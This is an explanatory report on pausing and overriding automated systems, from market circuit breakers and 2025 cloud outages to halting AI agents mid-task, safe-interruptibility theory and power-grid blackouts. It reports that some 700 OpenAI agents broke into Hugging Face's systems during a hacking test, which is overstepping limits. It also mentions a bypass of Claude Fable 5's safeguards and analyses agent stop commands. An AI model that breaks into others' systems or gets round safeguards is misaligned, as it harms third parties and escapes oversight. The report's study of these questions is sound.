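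But CME's pause also affected only one market, since shares and share funds kept trading during those five seconds. It probably caused less displacement because the same futures contract traded nowhere else, whereas NYSE's shares traded on many exchanges, and because five seconds was too short for most people to move their business. Futures were also leading the fall, so buyers who returned there could steady share prices as well. IFM noted that futures volume had surged to eight times that of the largest fund tracking the index.

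Later events support coordination, with some qualifications. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, mostly in the first hours of trading. Each pause applied on every exchange, so traders could not move orders for a paused share to another exchange. Problems arose instead between funds and the shares they held. Traders value these funds by adding up the prices of their shares, which they could not do while many of those shares were paused or had not opened. Some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

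In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 stopped the whole US stock market for 15 minutes on four days, along with futures and options. Prices did not always recover, and on 16 March they ended the day about 12 per cent lower. But trading resumed each time without the absurd prices of 2010. This is the best evidence that pausing everything together works, although many rules had changed since 2010, so the improvement can't be attributed to the pauses alone.

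China's experience in January 2016 shows that coordinating halts across markets is not enough. Its new circuit breaker stopped shares and index futures together for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall, and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. It closed the market early on its first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, within half an hour of the opening, and regulators scrapped it that night.

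The two limits were so close together that, after the first pause, anyone who still wanted to sell had a strong reason to do it immediately. Researchers call this the magnet effect. In a model published by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing in 2024, investors who expect a halt reduce their positions early because they will not be able to later. This makes prices more volatile near the limit and the halt itself more likely. The effect need not be large in every market, and the US pauses in 2020 did not set off a similar rush.

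The effect of a pause also depends on why prices are falling. On 7 April 2025, after the United States announced sweeping tariffs, Japan's index futures hit their limit and the Osaka exchange paused trading in them for ten minutes, before the Tokyo stock market had opened. The Nikkei 225 index of leading shares still ended the day nearly 8 per cent lower, because investors were responding to real news that a pause could not change. In 2010, by contrast, many of the lowest prices occurred only because buyers were briefly absent.

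By these standards, pausing London's nickel trading early on 8 March 2022 would have had a reasonable chance of helping. Shanghai had already stopped trading, so London would have joined an existing pause, and much of the last surge looks like the result of a shortage of sellers at a quiet hour. But exchanges can only pause the trading they run. Banks could still have demanded cash from clients with private nickel contracts, and a pause would have helped those clients only if the banks had kept using Monday's price, as the LME's clearing house did.

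## What happens when computer services and AI agents are stopped partway?

Stopping part of a computer service can leave changes half made, programs waiting for an answer, and a surge of requests when the service comes back. By contrast, when an exchange pauses trading, waiting orders keep their place and the last price stays on the screen. Google, Amazon and Cloudflare each published a detailed account of a large 2025 outage in which engineers switched off an automatic function. This helped at Google and Amazon but caused the outage at Cloudflare.

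### Google's off switch

Before Google's cloud carries out any request from a customer's software, a program called Service Control checks that the customer has permission and is within its quota. On 29 May 2025, Google added quota checks to this program, but the new code could not handle a blank field. The code did not run until 12 June, at about 10:45am Pacific time, when someone entered a policy that used it. The policy had blank fields, and copies of it reached every region within seconds. Service Control crashed around the world, restarted and crashed again.

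Google's engineers had built an emergency off switch, or "red button", for the new checks. According to Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces, the engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the checks everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the policy database. Engineers slowed the restarts and sent some traffic to other databases, but full recovery in the Iowa region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes.

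The off switch was still the right choice, since Service Control would otherwise have kept crashing, but it had no way to spread out the restarts. Besides restarting programs in groups, engineers can make each program wait a random time before retrying, and lengthen the maximum wait after each failure. If 1,000 programs each retry at a random moment in the next 64 seconds, the database receives about 16 requests a second.

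Much of the harm fell on customers. Ventrata, which sells booking software, had trouble with its clients' online checkouts and payments. GitLab, which hosts software projects, had a backlog of automated jobs, according to its *Incident Review*. The outage also took down Google's status page, and Google first acknowledged the problem there after about an hour. Some customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google's cloud, so they had to decide what to do about their systems without knowing what was wrong.

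Google now plans to let requests through when one of these checks breaks. Customers would stay online, but the quota would not be enforced in the meantime, so one customer could use capacity that others need.

A year later, an emergency stop in India moved load to a parallel path, much as in the four-node grid. A fire at another company's data centre in Delhi forced a power shutdown of network equipment there, according to Google Cloud (2026). Google rerouted the traffic, which then exceeded capacity in several Indian cities. Customers in and around Delhi, Mumbai and Chennai had intermittently slow connections for about two weeks. There was probably no better option than the shutdown during the fire.

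### Amazon's repairs

Programs find Amazon's DynamoDB database through DNS, the internet's address book. On the night of 19 October 2025, two copies of an automatic program were updating DynamoDB's DNS entry at the same time. One was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set during its routine clean-up, which left the entry empty. The automation could not repair the entry, so engineers repaired it by hand.

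AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how that repair led to further problems.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 October, 23:48 | DynamoDB's address disappears |
| 20 October, 2:25 | Engineers restore the address, but customers still can't start new virtual servers |
| 4:14 | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting selected management computers |
| 5:28 | New virtual servers begin to start again |
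| 6:21 | A backlog delays the network settings that new servers need |
| 9:36 | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 13:50 | New servers start normally again |
| 14:09 | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |

Amazon places new virtual servers only on physical machines that hold a current lease from a management program. The program renews each lease by checking the machine every few minutes, and these checks need DynamoDB. During the outage, leases expired on healthy machines, so customers could not start new servers. Once DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue.

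Amazon had no established procedure for this. Its engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted some of the management computers, which emptied the queues and ended the overload. At Google, restarts had caused the overload. The difference is probably that Amazon's engineers had already limited new work and restarted only selected computers, which discarded old requests that were slowing everything down.

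The switch-off at 9:36 was a true override, and it clearly helped. A load balancer spreads incoming traffic across several servers, and health checks remove any server that seems to be broken. That morning, new servers were entering service before their network settings arrived, so healthy equipment sometimes failed the checks. It kept dropping out and coming back at the next check, which put so much load on the checking system that automatic failover began removing capacity from whole sites. When engineers switched off the failover, the healthy equipment returned and the connection errors stopped. With failover off, equipment that really failed would have stayed in service, but the failover had become the main cause of the errors.

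The harm from limiting new work fell mostly on customers who needed new servers. Some of their requests failed until early afternoon, while servers that were already running stayed up. Amazon also delayed background jobs on its Lambda service to prioritise requests that somebody was waiting on, and cleared that backlog by 14:15. These were deliberate sacrifices of the kind that grid operators make. The faults themselves harmed other customers. For example, people phoning companies that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence.

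Afterwards, Amazon switched off the faulty address automation worldwide until it could fix the problem. It also decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover. Like a price band, this limit would let the automatic system keep working but prevent it from making too large a change at once.

### The kill switch at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries traffic for websites and filters out attacks. On 5 December 2025, it was increasing how much of each request its filter could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Engineers released this change gradually, then noticed that an internal tool for testing new filter rules could not handle the larger size (Cloudflare, 2025). The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so they switched it off.

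Staff disabled the rule with a kill switch that turns a rule off on every server within seconds. They followed the standard procedure and had used the switch in earlier incidents, but never on a rule that ran another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but a fault that had been in the code for years then made it try to read the rule's results, and it failed when it found none.

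Websites returned errors for about 25 minutes. The affected customers accounted for 28 per cent of the web traffic Cloudflare served. Engineers reversed the change at 9:11 UTC, and all traffic was back to normal a minute later, because the system that had spread the fault also delivered the correction within seconds.

The Cloudflare outage comes close to a full case of harm from an override. It harmed Cloudflare's customers and their visitors, and it would not have happened if engineers had left the tool running. The only doubt is whether the tool counts as an automated controller, because the test rules examined traffic automatically but did not act on it.

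The engineers took care with the change that looked risky but quickly switched off the tool, which looked harmless. If they had switched it off on a few servers first, they would probably have found the fault there. Making every use of a kill switch gradual would sometimes prolong an outage, such as when a rule is blocking legitimate traffic everywhere. But the switch-off on 5 December was not urgent, so it could have been gradual.

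After a longer outage on 18 November, Cloudflare had already planned more careful checks on emergency configuration changes, but had not finished putting them in place. On 19 December, Cloudflare (2025) named the plan "Code Orange: Fail Small" and put it ahead of all other work.

### Cars waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but asked for confirmation so often that a backlog built up. Cars waiting for an answer blocked streets. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them.

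SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's filing to the state regulator, gives the best public figures. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area and counted 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, describe these as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but many cars must have stopped more than once. In 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on, and staff had to retrieve it in the other cases, a little over 60.

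The people who bore the cost were often not Waymo's customers:

- A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Firefighters had to move a car that was in the way at the burning substation, and another car blocked a fire crew heading to a different fire.
- One public transport vehicle waited 41 minutes.
- Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, which took more than two and a half hours in total. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold.

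Having a driverless car request human confirmation is a sensible precaution for one car, but it works badly when the same problem makes hundreds of cars send requests at once. If 800 cars each need help once every two hours and each answer takes a minute, about seven employees are busy on average. If a power cut makes each car request help every ten minutes, that number rises to 80. Waymo told the city's supervisors that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED.

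The early stops don't meet the second part of the test because nobody overrode the cars when they first stalled. The cars stopped by design, and people were too slow to release them. The override came later, when Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to leave the road and the company complied, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to traffic.

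Waymo suspended service at 5:55pm, and the city received the most reports of problems between 6pm and 8pm. This timing doesn't show that the suspension made things worse, because cars already stuck in traffic could not leave immediately, and people may have reported cars that had been standing for some time. SFMTA says it can't separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut in its records. Returning the cars in waves was probably wise, since sending hundreds of them to a few depots at the same time would have caused new congestion.

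Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that this is reasonable, although Waymo has not said how many depended on a remote employee's answer. A car that requests help less often blocks fewer streets but also gets less help at intersections it misjudges.

### Claude Fable 5 goes offline

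On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then one of its most capable AI models. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

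The many companies that had built Fable 5 into their products handled its disappearance in different ways. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) records that users who selected Fable 5 in GitLab's agent chat received an error until they switched to another model by hand. Notion, which makes note and document software, moved customer-built agents that used Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026).

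GitLab's users knew immediately that something was wrong, but their work stopped until they acted. Notion's agents could carry on with another model, but it may interpret the same instructions differently, and a customer who missed the notice might not check the results. Switching models seems preferable for an agent that summarises meetings, while stopping with an error may be safer for one that changes customer records.

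The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access had returned worldwide. Notion's incident had lasted almost 19 days. Perez adds that access returned in stages, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block a way around the model's safeguards. The government had cited that weakness, while Anthropic considered it narrow and already known.

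The withdrawal harmed people the order did not cover, because Anthropic had no narrower way to comply. Staff at the London Metal Exchange similarly could not suspend one price band without suspending the other. But it is unclear whether the total harm would have been smaller without the order, since that depends on how dangerous the weakness was. The recorded harm to users was modest. GitLab and Notion listed errors and substitutions, but no agents that left work half done.

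### Other agents halted in 2026

Agents can also fail together because they share a safety service. On 27 February 2026, Google changed the settings of a filter that supports all of its Gemini models, and some requests then overloaded the filter. Google Cloud reports that customers received errors for almost two hours and the fault also affected products built on Gemini, including Google's AI support agent. Unlike Knight Capital, Google fixed the fault by rolling back the change, and it also added capacity.

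In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. Hugging Face could act quickly because the agents were intruders and none of its customers depended on what they were doing. Deciding whether to stop an agent is harder when it is halfway through a customer's work.

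Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm. In about 80 per cent of them, nobody stopped the system. In the incidents where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means for it. This is good evidence that missing stops are a common problem. It is of little use for estimating how often stops cause harm, because an early stop that prevents an accident is unlikely to appear in a collection of accidents.

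These cases are incidents, so nobody could compare a halt with what would have happened without it. No experiment from 2026 appears to have halted agents at random points on live infrastructure and measured the effect on other users.

### Halting an agent in the middle of a task

Without such experiments, engineers can still work out in advance how a stop command might go wrong. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, did this for a coding agent inside a typical AI company. They used a method from aviation and other safety-critical industries called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis. It has four steps:

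1. Define the losses to avoid, such as losing control of the company's code.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information each controller receives.
3. For each command, ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, to omit it, to give it too early or too late, or to keep it up for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out how each dangerous command could come about, and how a correct command could fail to have its intended effect.

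One command was to kill a running copy of the agent. The analysis produced four scenarios that matter most for people outside the task. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Scenario | Example | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| The stop falls between the destructive and constructive halves of a task | An agent deletes 400 staff accounts to recreate them with new permissions, and someone stops it after it has recreated 50 | The 350 people who can't log in |
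| The stop reaches the wrong copy | An engineer stops an agent that is restoring a payroll database, while a faulty agent with a similar name continues | Staff waiting to be paid, and anyone the faulty agent affects |
| The stopped agent held a lock | An agent has reserved a stock list so that no other program can change it, and the reservation remains | Shops that can't record sales |
| The agent has already passed on its output | An automatic system installs the agent's faulty code before the stop | Users of every service that runs the code |

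These scenarios come from analysis, not observed events. A language model wrote about 250 detailed scenarios, Carlucci and colleagues checked them, and a second copy of the model sorted them into broader types. The team worked from public documents and describes the results as candidates that companies should test against their own systems. It did not estimate how likely each one is.

Related problems have occurred in ordinary computing, however. During Amazon's outage, an automatic process tried to replace the servers behind some customers' Redshift databases but could not start the new ones. The databases were stuck partway through the change and could not answer queries. Amazon finished restoring them the next morning. A fault interrupted this process, but a person's stop command could leave a system in much the same condition.

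Many databases prevent half-finished changes by grouping steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. This is difficult when an agent's task involves several companies' systems. If an agent is stopped after cancelling a hotel booking but before making a new one elsewhere, no database can restore the old booking once the hotel has given the room to someone else.

A well-known remedy for abandoned locks is to make them expire unless their holders keep renewing them, so a stopped agent can't block others for ever. But expiry can spread the damage when many programs lose contact with the same service. Amazon's leases had to be renewed in this way, and when the renewals failed, thousands of healthy machines could have become unavailable for new work at the same time.

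The best time to stop an agent also differs between the scenarios. Stopping it early is more likely to interrupt a change it could have finished safely, but waiting lets more of its output reach other systems. Carlucci and colleagues assume that a human reviews a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it ends. An agent that moves on to other work and acts every ten seconds would take another 180 actions before that review. Someone deciding whether to stop it therefore needs to know which step it has reached and where its earlier output went.

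Even a well-timed stop may not prevent further problems. An agent may have started a scheduled job that keeps running after the agent stops. Undoing the agent's work can cause new damage if other people have already built on it. And if staff often stop agents that are working normally, their colleagues may take the next stop less seriously.

### What safe interruptibility proves

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, is the best-known mathematical work on stopping AI agents. It deals with a different problem, which is how repeated stops affect what an agent learns. Its example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, and fetching earns a larger reward. When it rains, a person stops the robot outside and takes it back in.

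Suppose a robot earns 10 points for fetching a box from outside, 6 for sorting, and nothing if someone brings it in because of rain. If it rains half the time, going outside earns an average of 5 points. A robot that learns from its average results will therefore come to prefer sorting, even on dry days, although the person only wanted to protect it from the rain.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best without any interruptions. In their mathematics, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's choice of action with one that the operator has specified. Whether learning goes wrong then depends on how the agent scores its actions:

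- **Q-learning** scores an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the *best* next action. Going outside is worth 10 points, because the best next action is to fetch a box, whether or not a person steps in.
- **Sarsa** uses the next action that the robot *actually takes*. Going outside is worth 10 points on dry days and nothing on wet ones, so its score settles at about 5.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The probability of an interruption can rise towards certainty, provided it rises slowly enough for the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. They also extended the idea to an idealised agent too demanding for any real computer to run.

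The theorem concerns what the agent learns and sets no limit on how the interruption affects anyone else. If a person stops the robot in a doorway, where it blocks the fire exit, the robot can still count as safely interruptible. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can reach any situation from any other, which rules out permanent damage. The theorem covers particular learning rules, not the language models behind most current agents.

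When several agents learn in the same environment, one can learn from another's interruptions. Suppose two robots share a corridor, and a person often stops the first one there. The second robot may learn to avoid the corridor although nobody has ever stopped it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem with a definition that has two requirements. Interruptions must not prevent the agents from trying every combination of situation and action, and the way the agents learn from a given experience must not depend on how often interruptions happen.

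Agents can provably meet this definition if each one sees what all the others do and uses a suitable learning rule. The same learning rule is not enough when each agent sees only its own actions, because a change in another agent's behaviour then looks like a change in the world. This can be fixed if every agent detects when any of them has been interrupted and discards what it observed at that moment.

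This protects the agents' learning, but the calculation still leaves out the people affected by a stop. Discarding the observations may even hide the harm. If the first robot blocks the corridor whenever someone stops it, the second robot's delays are evidence that this is a bad place to stop, and the method discards that evidence by design.

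## Do overrides do more harm than good?

Nobody has counted the helpful and harmful overrides of automated infrastructure controllers, so there is no overall answer. The best evidence comes from power grids, and it mostly favours intervening, provided that operators act early and use a remedy they have calculated beforehand. Some of the largest blackouts spread because people did too little or acted too late.

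### Why accident reports give a skewed answer

Successful interventions get little attention. On 8 September 2000, the Lukmanier and San Bernardino lines, which carry power through the Swiss Alps towards Italy, failed within 25 minutes of each other. Italy raised its power stations' output by 1,800 MW, and the grid held. On 28 September 2003, the same two lines failed 24 minutes apart, and almost all of Italy lost power. At least four inquiries examined the blackout. For the 2000 incident, the sources listed in *Report on the Events of September 28th, 2003* (2004), by the Italian and French energy regulators, AEEG and CRE, include two pages of a UCTE annual report.

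This imbalance can make overrides seem far more harmful than they are. Suppose operators override automated controllers 1,000 times, and ten of these overrides cause harm elsewhere. Investigators report on all ten, and on five of the other 990. Two-thirds of the reports then describe a harmful override, although only 1 per cent of overrides did harm.

Records can also err in the other direction. If a dispatcher relieves one line and slightly overloads a neighbouring operator's line, the dispatcher logs a success, and the neighbour may never learn why the load rose. Minor harm elsewhere is therefore probably under-reported too, and nobody knows which of the two errors is larger.

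Investigators usually rely on simulation to estimate what would have happened without an override. For the North American blackout of August 2003, they recalculated the state of the grid 240 times for each simulated second, and the results closely matched the recordings for almost five minutes after the critical line failed. That match is good reason to trust the simulation of what happened, but there are no recordings to check a simulation of what would have happened otherwise.

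### How 1,500 MW might have saved the north-east

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in Ohio and spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It affected about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003).

By 15:41, the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had lost three 345 kV lines near Cleveland because they had touched trees. Their load moved to smaller lines, which also began to fail. At 16:05:57, a relay disconnected another large line, Sammis-Star, and the local problem became a cascade. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, concluded that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then, about 2.4 per cent of the demand the blackout affected, could have averted the blackout.

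The timing of the load cut mattered as much as its size. Less than five minutes after Sammis-Star tripped, relays began disconnecting about 1,750 MW of load in the Cleveland area, more than the inquiry's figure. By then the area was losing both its own power stations and its links to the rest of the grid, so even that cut was too small.

The estimate somewhat overstates what FirstEnergy could have done. Even with 1,500 MW less demand, Sammis-Star would have carried 101 per cent of its rated current. The company could disconnect few customers by remote control, and its plan for rotating power cuts relied on sending staff to the switches. Its operators also didn't know they had an emergency, because their alarm system had failed at 14:14.

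Automatic protection left people even less time to act. Relays in Ohio and Michigan responded to heavy load and low voltage as if they were short circuits, and disconnected lines that might have lasted longer. One smaller line had carried 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force thought that without these relay trips the grid might have stayed stable for another 15 minutes to an hour, perhaps long enough for someone to recognise the problem and disconnect customers.

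### Nine minutes lost in Switzerland

In the Italian blackout, operators tried the wrong remedy. The Lukmanier line tripped at 03:01 after electricity jumped from it to a tree. Swiss operators spent nine minutes trying to reconnect it, which could not work because the alternating voltages at its two ends were 42 degrees out of step and the line could be reconnected only below 30 degrees. AEEG and CRE found that a simple calculation the day before would have predicted this.

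At 03:10, the Swiss coordinator asked Italy to cut its imports by 300 MW. Italy cut them by slightly more, but the reduction was spread over its borders with several countries, so it barely relieved the overloaded San Bernardino line. That line tripped at 03:25, and Italy separated from the European grid about a minute later.

A larger remedy was available because Italy was using almost 3,500 MW to pump water into reservoirs, and the Swiss operators' own checklist required them to ask Italy to stop the pumps. The French grid company showed that a quick response was possible. It noticed a potential overload on its own grid, and at 03:02 it ordered two power stations to raise their output, which they had done by 03:10.

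AEEG and CRE put most of the blame on the Swiss companies, which refused to give them information. The two regulators oversaw the other two countries' grids, so their account may be one-sided, and the parties disagree about what they said on the phone at 03:10. But the times of the main events come from UCTE and the Swiss government, and the success in 2000 supports the view that a faster, larger change would have helped. The two nights were similar but not identical, so the comparison is strong evidence but not proof.

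### How relays and people contained the 2006 disturbance

When the European grid split in November 2006, relays prevented a collapse in the first few seconds, and people handled most of the restoration. In the western part, staff disconnected about 660 MW of demand on top of the automatic cuts. Grid companies then manually started power stations, mostly hydroelectric, adding about 16,800 MW, nearly all of their declared reserve. The frequency returned to normal about 15 minutes after the split.

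Most of these actions were manual interventions that did not override automated controllers, but one useful action did override the load-frequency control program. Suppose an area is meant to export 1,000 MW over lines that have just tripped. The program would raise output to restore the exports, even if the frequency was already too high. Some operators therefore switched the program to respond only to frequency, and in other places it switched automatically.

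In the north-eastern part, the frequency was too high, so dispatchers told power stations to reduce output. Poland and the Czech Republic made more than half of the reduction. This increased the flow from Germany, where wind farms were reconnecting, and helped overload Polish and Czech lines. Operators responded by raising output in south-western Poland, reducing it in eastern Germany and starting more pumps. This relieved the lines for some minutes, until engineers reconnected the western and north-eastern parts at 22:47.

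UCTE credits the automatic measures and the later manual ones with preventing a Europe-wide blackout. It represents the companies that took those measures and did not audit the information they supplied. But the western area clearly could not have reconnected its customers without replacing the missing power. It is less certain that the whole continent would have lost power without the manual actions, because UCTE did not simulate that case.

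### What records of AI incidents can measure

Perez's finding that nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of AI incidents comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harm and near harm. Perez took 1,480 incidents from it and used 80 of them to develop the questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 by whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Neither model had access to the other's answers.

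Perez removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, nothing stopped the system. A stop was available but unused in 340 of those, and in the other 632 a stop was possible but the technology or legal authority for it was missing. The 340 cases are the closest to ones in which an operator could have overridden a controller but didn't.

In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on feasibility in only about 60 per cent. Perez resolved the disagreements using rules set in advance and personally decided those that involved agents or physical harm. A recheck of 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed changed five of them. The total of 972 is therefore more reliable than its split into 340 and 632.

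The figures show that stops are often missing, but they do not measure how often stops cause harm, because the models did not classify whether a stop hurt other users. The definition of a stop also includes court orders and product withdrawals, so it is much broader than an operator's override. Only 32 of the 241 stops were technical cut-offs that acted in real time. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. A security robot that ran into a child at a shopping centre therefore appears under "no stop", although the centre took its robots out of service within days.

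### Models that include the operator

Simulations can compare the same failure with and without a response, which accident records can't do. *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics*, by Anghel, Werley and Motter, simulates a 100-node grid that supplies about 2,000 MW to local customers. Overloaded lines heat up gradually and fail when they become too hot. One test starts by removing four important lines, which overloads four others by 8 to 20 per cent.

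| Response | Demand cut off (MW) | Duration (hours) | Energy not supplied (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 974 | 21.3 | About 20,700 |
| Disconnect some customers | 108 | 25 | 2,700 |
| Disconnect some customers and adjust power stations | 73 | 25 | About 1,800 |

With no response, the lines failed one after another over about four hours. The best response reduced the loss, measured as demand multiplied by duration (last column), by more than 90 per cent.

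In a separate test over a long period of random failures, Anghel and colleagues varied how soon the simulated operator acted. The average loss was lowest, at 0.35 MW, when the operator allowed lines to carry exactly their rated load. It rose to 10.7 MW when the operator held them to 90 per cent, because this disconnected customers the lines could have supplied. Tolerating overloads also raised the loss, to as much as 7.3 MW. Intervening too early can therefore cause as much loss as intervening too late, at least in this grid. The failure rates did not come from utility records, so the exact figures mean little for a real grid.

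In these tests, a program chose the best remedy for the whole network. It could not accidentally harm a neighbour by repairing one company's line, because it calculated the effect on both. The results therefore support well-informed intervention but provide little evidence about dispatchers who can see only part of the network.

*Impacts of Operators' Behavior on Reliability of Power Grids during Cascading Failures*, by Wang, Rahnamay-Naeini and colleagues, includes operator errors in its model of a standard test grid with 186 lines. At each step, the cascade either stops or takes out one more line, and it is less likely to stop when operators are more likely to make an error.

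The error rates come from a method the nuclear industry uses. A person diagnosing a problem under ordinary conditions has a 1 per cent chance of error. The method multiplies this by ten if there is barely enough time and by five if stress is extreme, so both together give 50 per cent. With extra time and ordinary stress, the chance is 0.1 per cent. The model also has a weight for how much an error matters at each stage. With the weight Wang and colleagues chose for a fast-moving cascade, a 50 per cent error rate would reduce the cascade's chance of stopping from 40 per cent to 10 per cent.

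In one comparison, very large blackouts were extremely rare when the grid ran at 75 per cent of its generating capacity and operators made no errors. Operator errors made them much more likely, and blackout sizes then followed a power law. At 90 per cent of capacity, the same pattern appeared even when operators made no errors. But when operators could disconnect almost any customer and lines tripped less readily, large blackouts stayed rare despite operator errors.

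Wang and colleagues compared fallible operators with perfect ones, so their results do not suggest that a grid would do better without operators. The results do suggest that training and more time would help, and that the freedom to disconnect customers can make up for some mistakes. The model's weights for the effect of errors are assumptions, so it is better for comparing conditions than for predicting blackouts.

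### Why trained people misjudge effects elsewhere

Operators usually have the best information about their own area and are responsible for protecting it. The electrical engineer Janusz Bialek, in *Why has it happened again?*, argued that the blackouts of 2003 and 2006 had the same underlying causes. Each utility looked after its own area, and none could see the whole system. Bialek blamed this on procedures that dated from before electricity companies traded widely across borders. AEEG and CRE disagree with him about trade, since Italy's imports on the night of its blackout were close to the forecast, but they also call for much better coordination.

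More information does not help if people don't believe it. In Ohio, FirstEnergy's equipment was sending accurate data to neighbouring control rooms throughout the afternoon, while its operators had no working alarms. A neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned at 14:32 and 15:19 about a line that had briefly tripped. FirstEnergy's staff had received no alarm, so they saw no problem. A nuclear power station called three times to report growing disturbances. One operator thought it might be "somebody else's problem", and at 15:56 the control room still suspected that AEP had lost equipment. AEP's staff also made a mistake by treating the recording of the trip as a fluke, even though their own technician had confirmed it.

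Operators also make errors when they rely on rules of thumb. The Swiss request for 300 MW would have brought Italy's imports back to the agreed schedule, but the danger came from the load on one line. AEEG and CRE illustrate the difference with three countries. Country A sells power to country C. Half of it flows directly, and half goes through country B. If A cuts its sales by 300 MW, the direct line carries only 150 MW less. To take 300 MW off that line, A would have to cut its sales by 600 MW. In 2006, the dispatchers in Germany who expected the busbar coupling to reduce the current had also relied on experience instead of calculation.

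Time pressure makes such shortcuts more tempting and makes it harder to agree on a remedy with another company. In Ohio, AEP identified possible overloads at 15:36 but by 15:50 had found no practical way to relieve them across company boundaries. The Swiss and German operators both had written procedures that might have prevented their mistakes, so having a procedure isn't enough if staff can't carry it out in the time available.

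Automation can also leave people out of practice. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the routine work and leave operators to take over when something unusual happens. Operators then need more skill than usual, but they have had less practice. They also need time to work out the process's state, because they have been watching it instead of controlling it. She recommended regular manual control or simulator training.

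FirstEnergy's operators had learned on the job, had never experienced a major disturbance and had no simulator training. European dispatchers were better trained for problems in their own area, but UCTE found that joint exercises with neighbours were not yet common. A dispatcher can therefore be highly skilled at running one grid and have almost no practice in predicting how a decision will affect neighbouring grids.

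### What experiments show about taking over

Most experiments score people on their own task, so they test attention and skill but not harm elsewhere. In one of the best-known, published by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, students monitored instruments in a simplified flight task, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although their other instruments contradicted it. Both kinds of error came from failing to override the aid.

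Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman reported in 2005 that an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft improved experienced air traffic controllers' performance and reduced their workload when the aid was reliable. When it missed a conflict, the controllers were less likely to notice it than when they worked without the aid.

Some skills may fade faster than others. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. This is more worrying for overrides in a coupled system than clumsy handling would be, because operators need the same kind of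 thinking to predict effects elsewhere.

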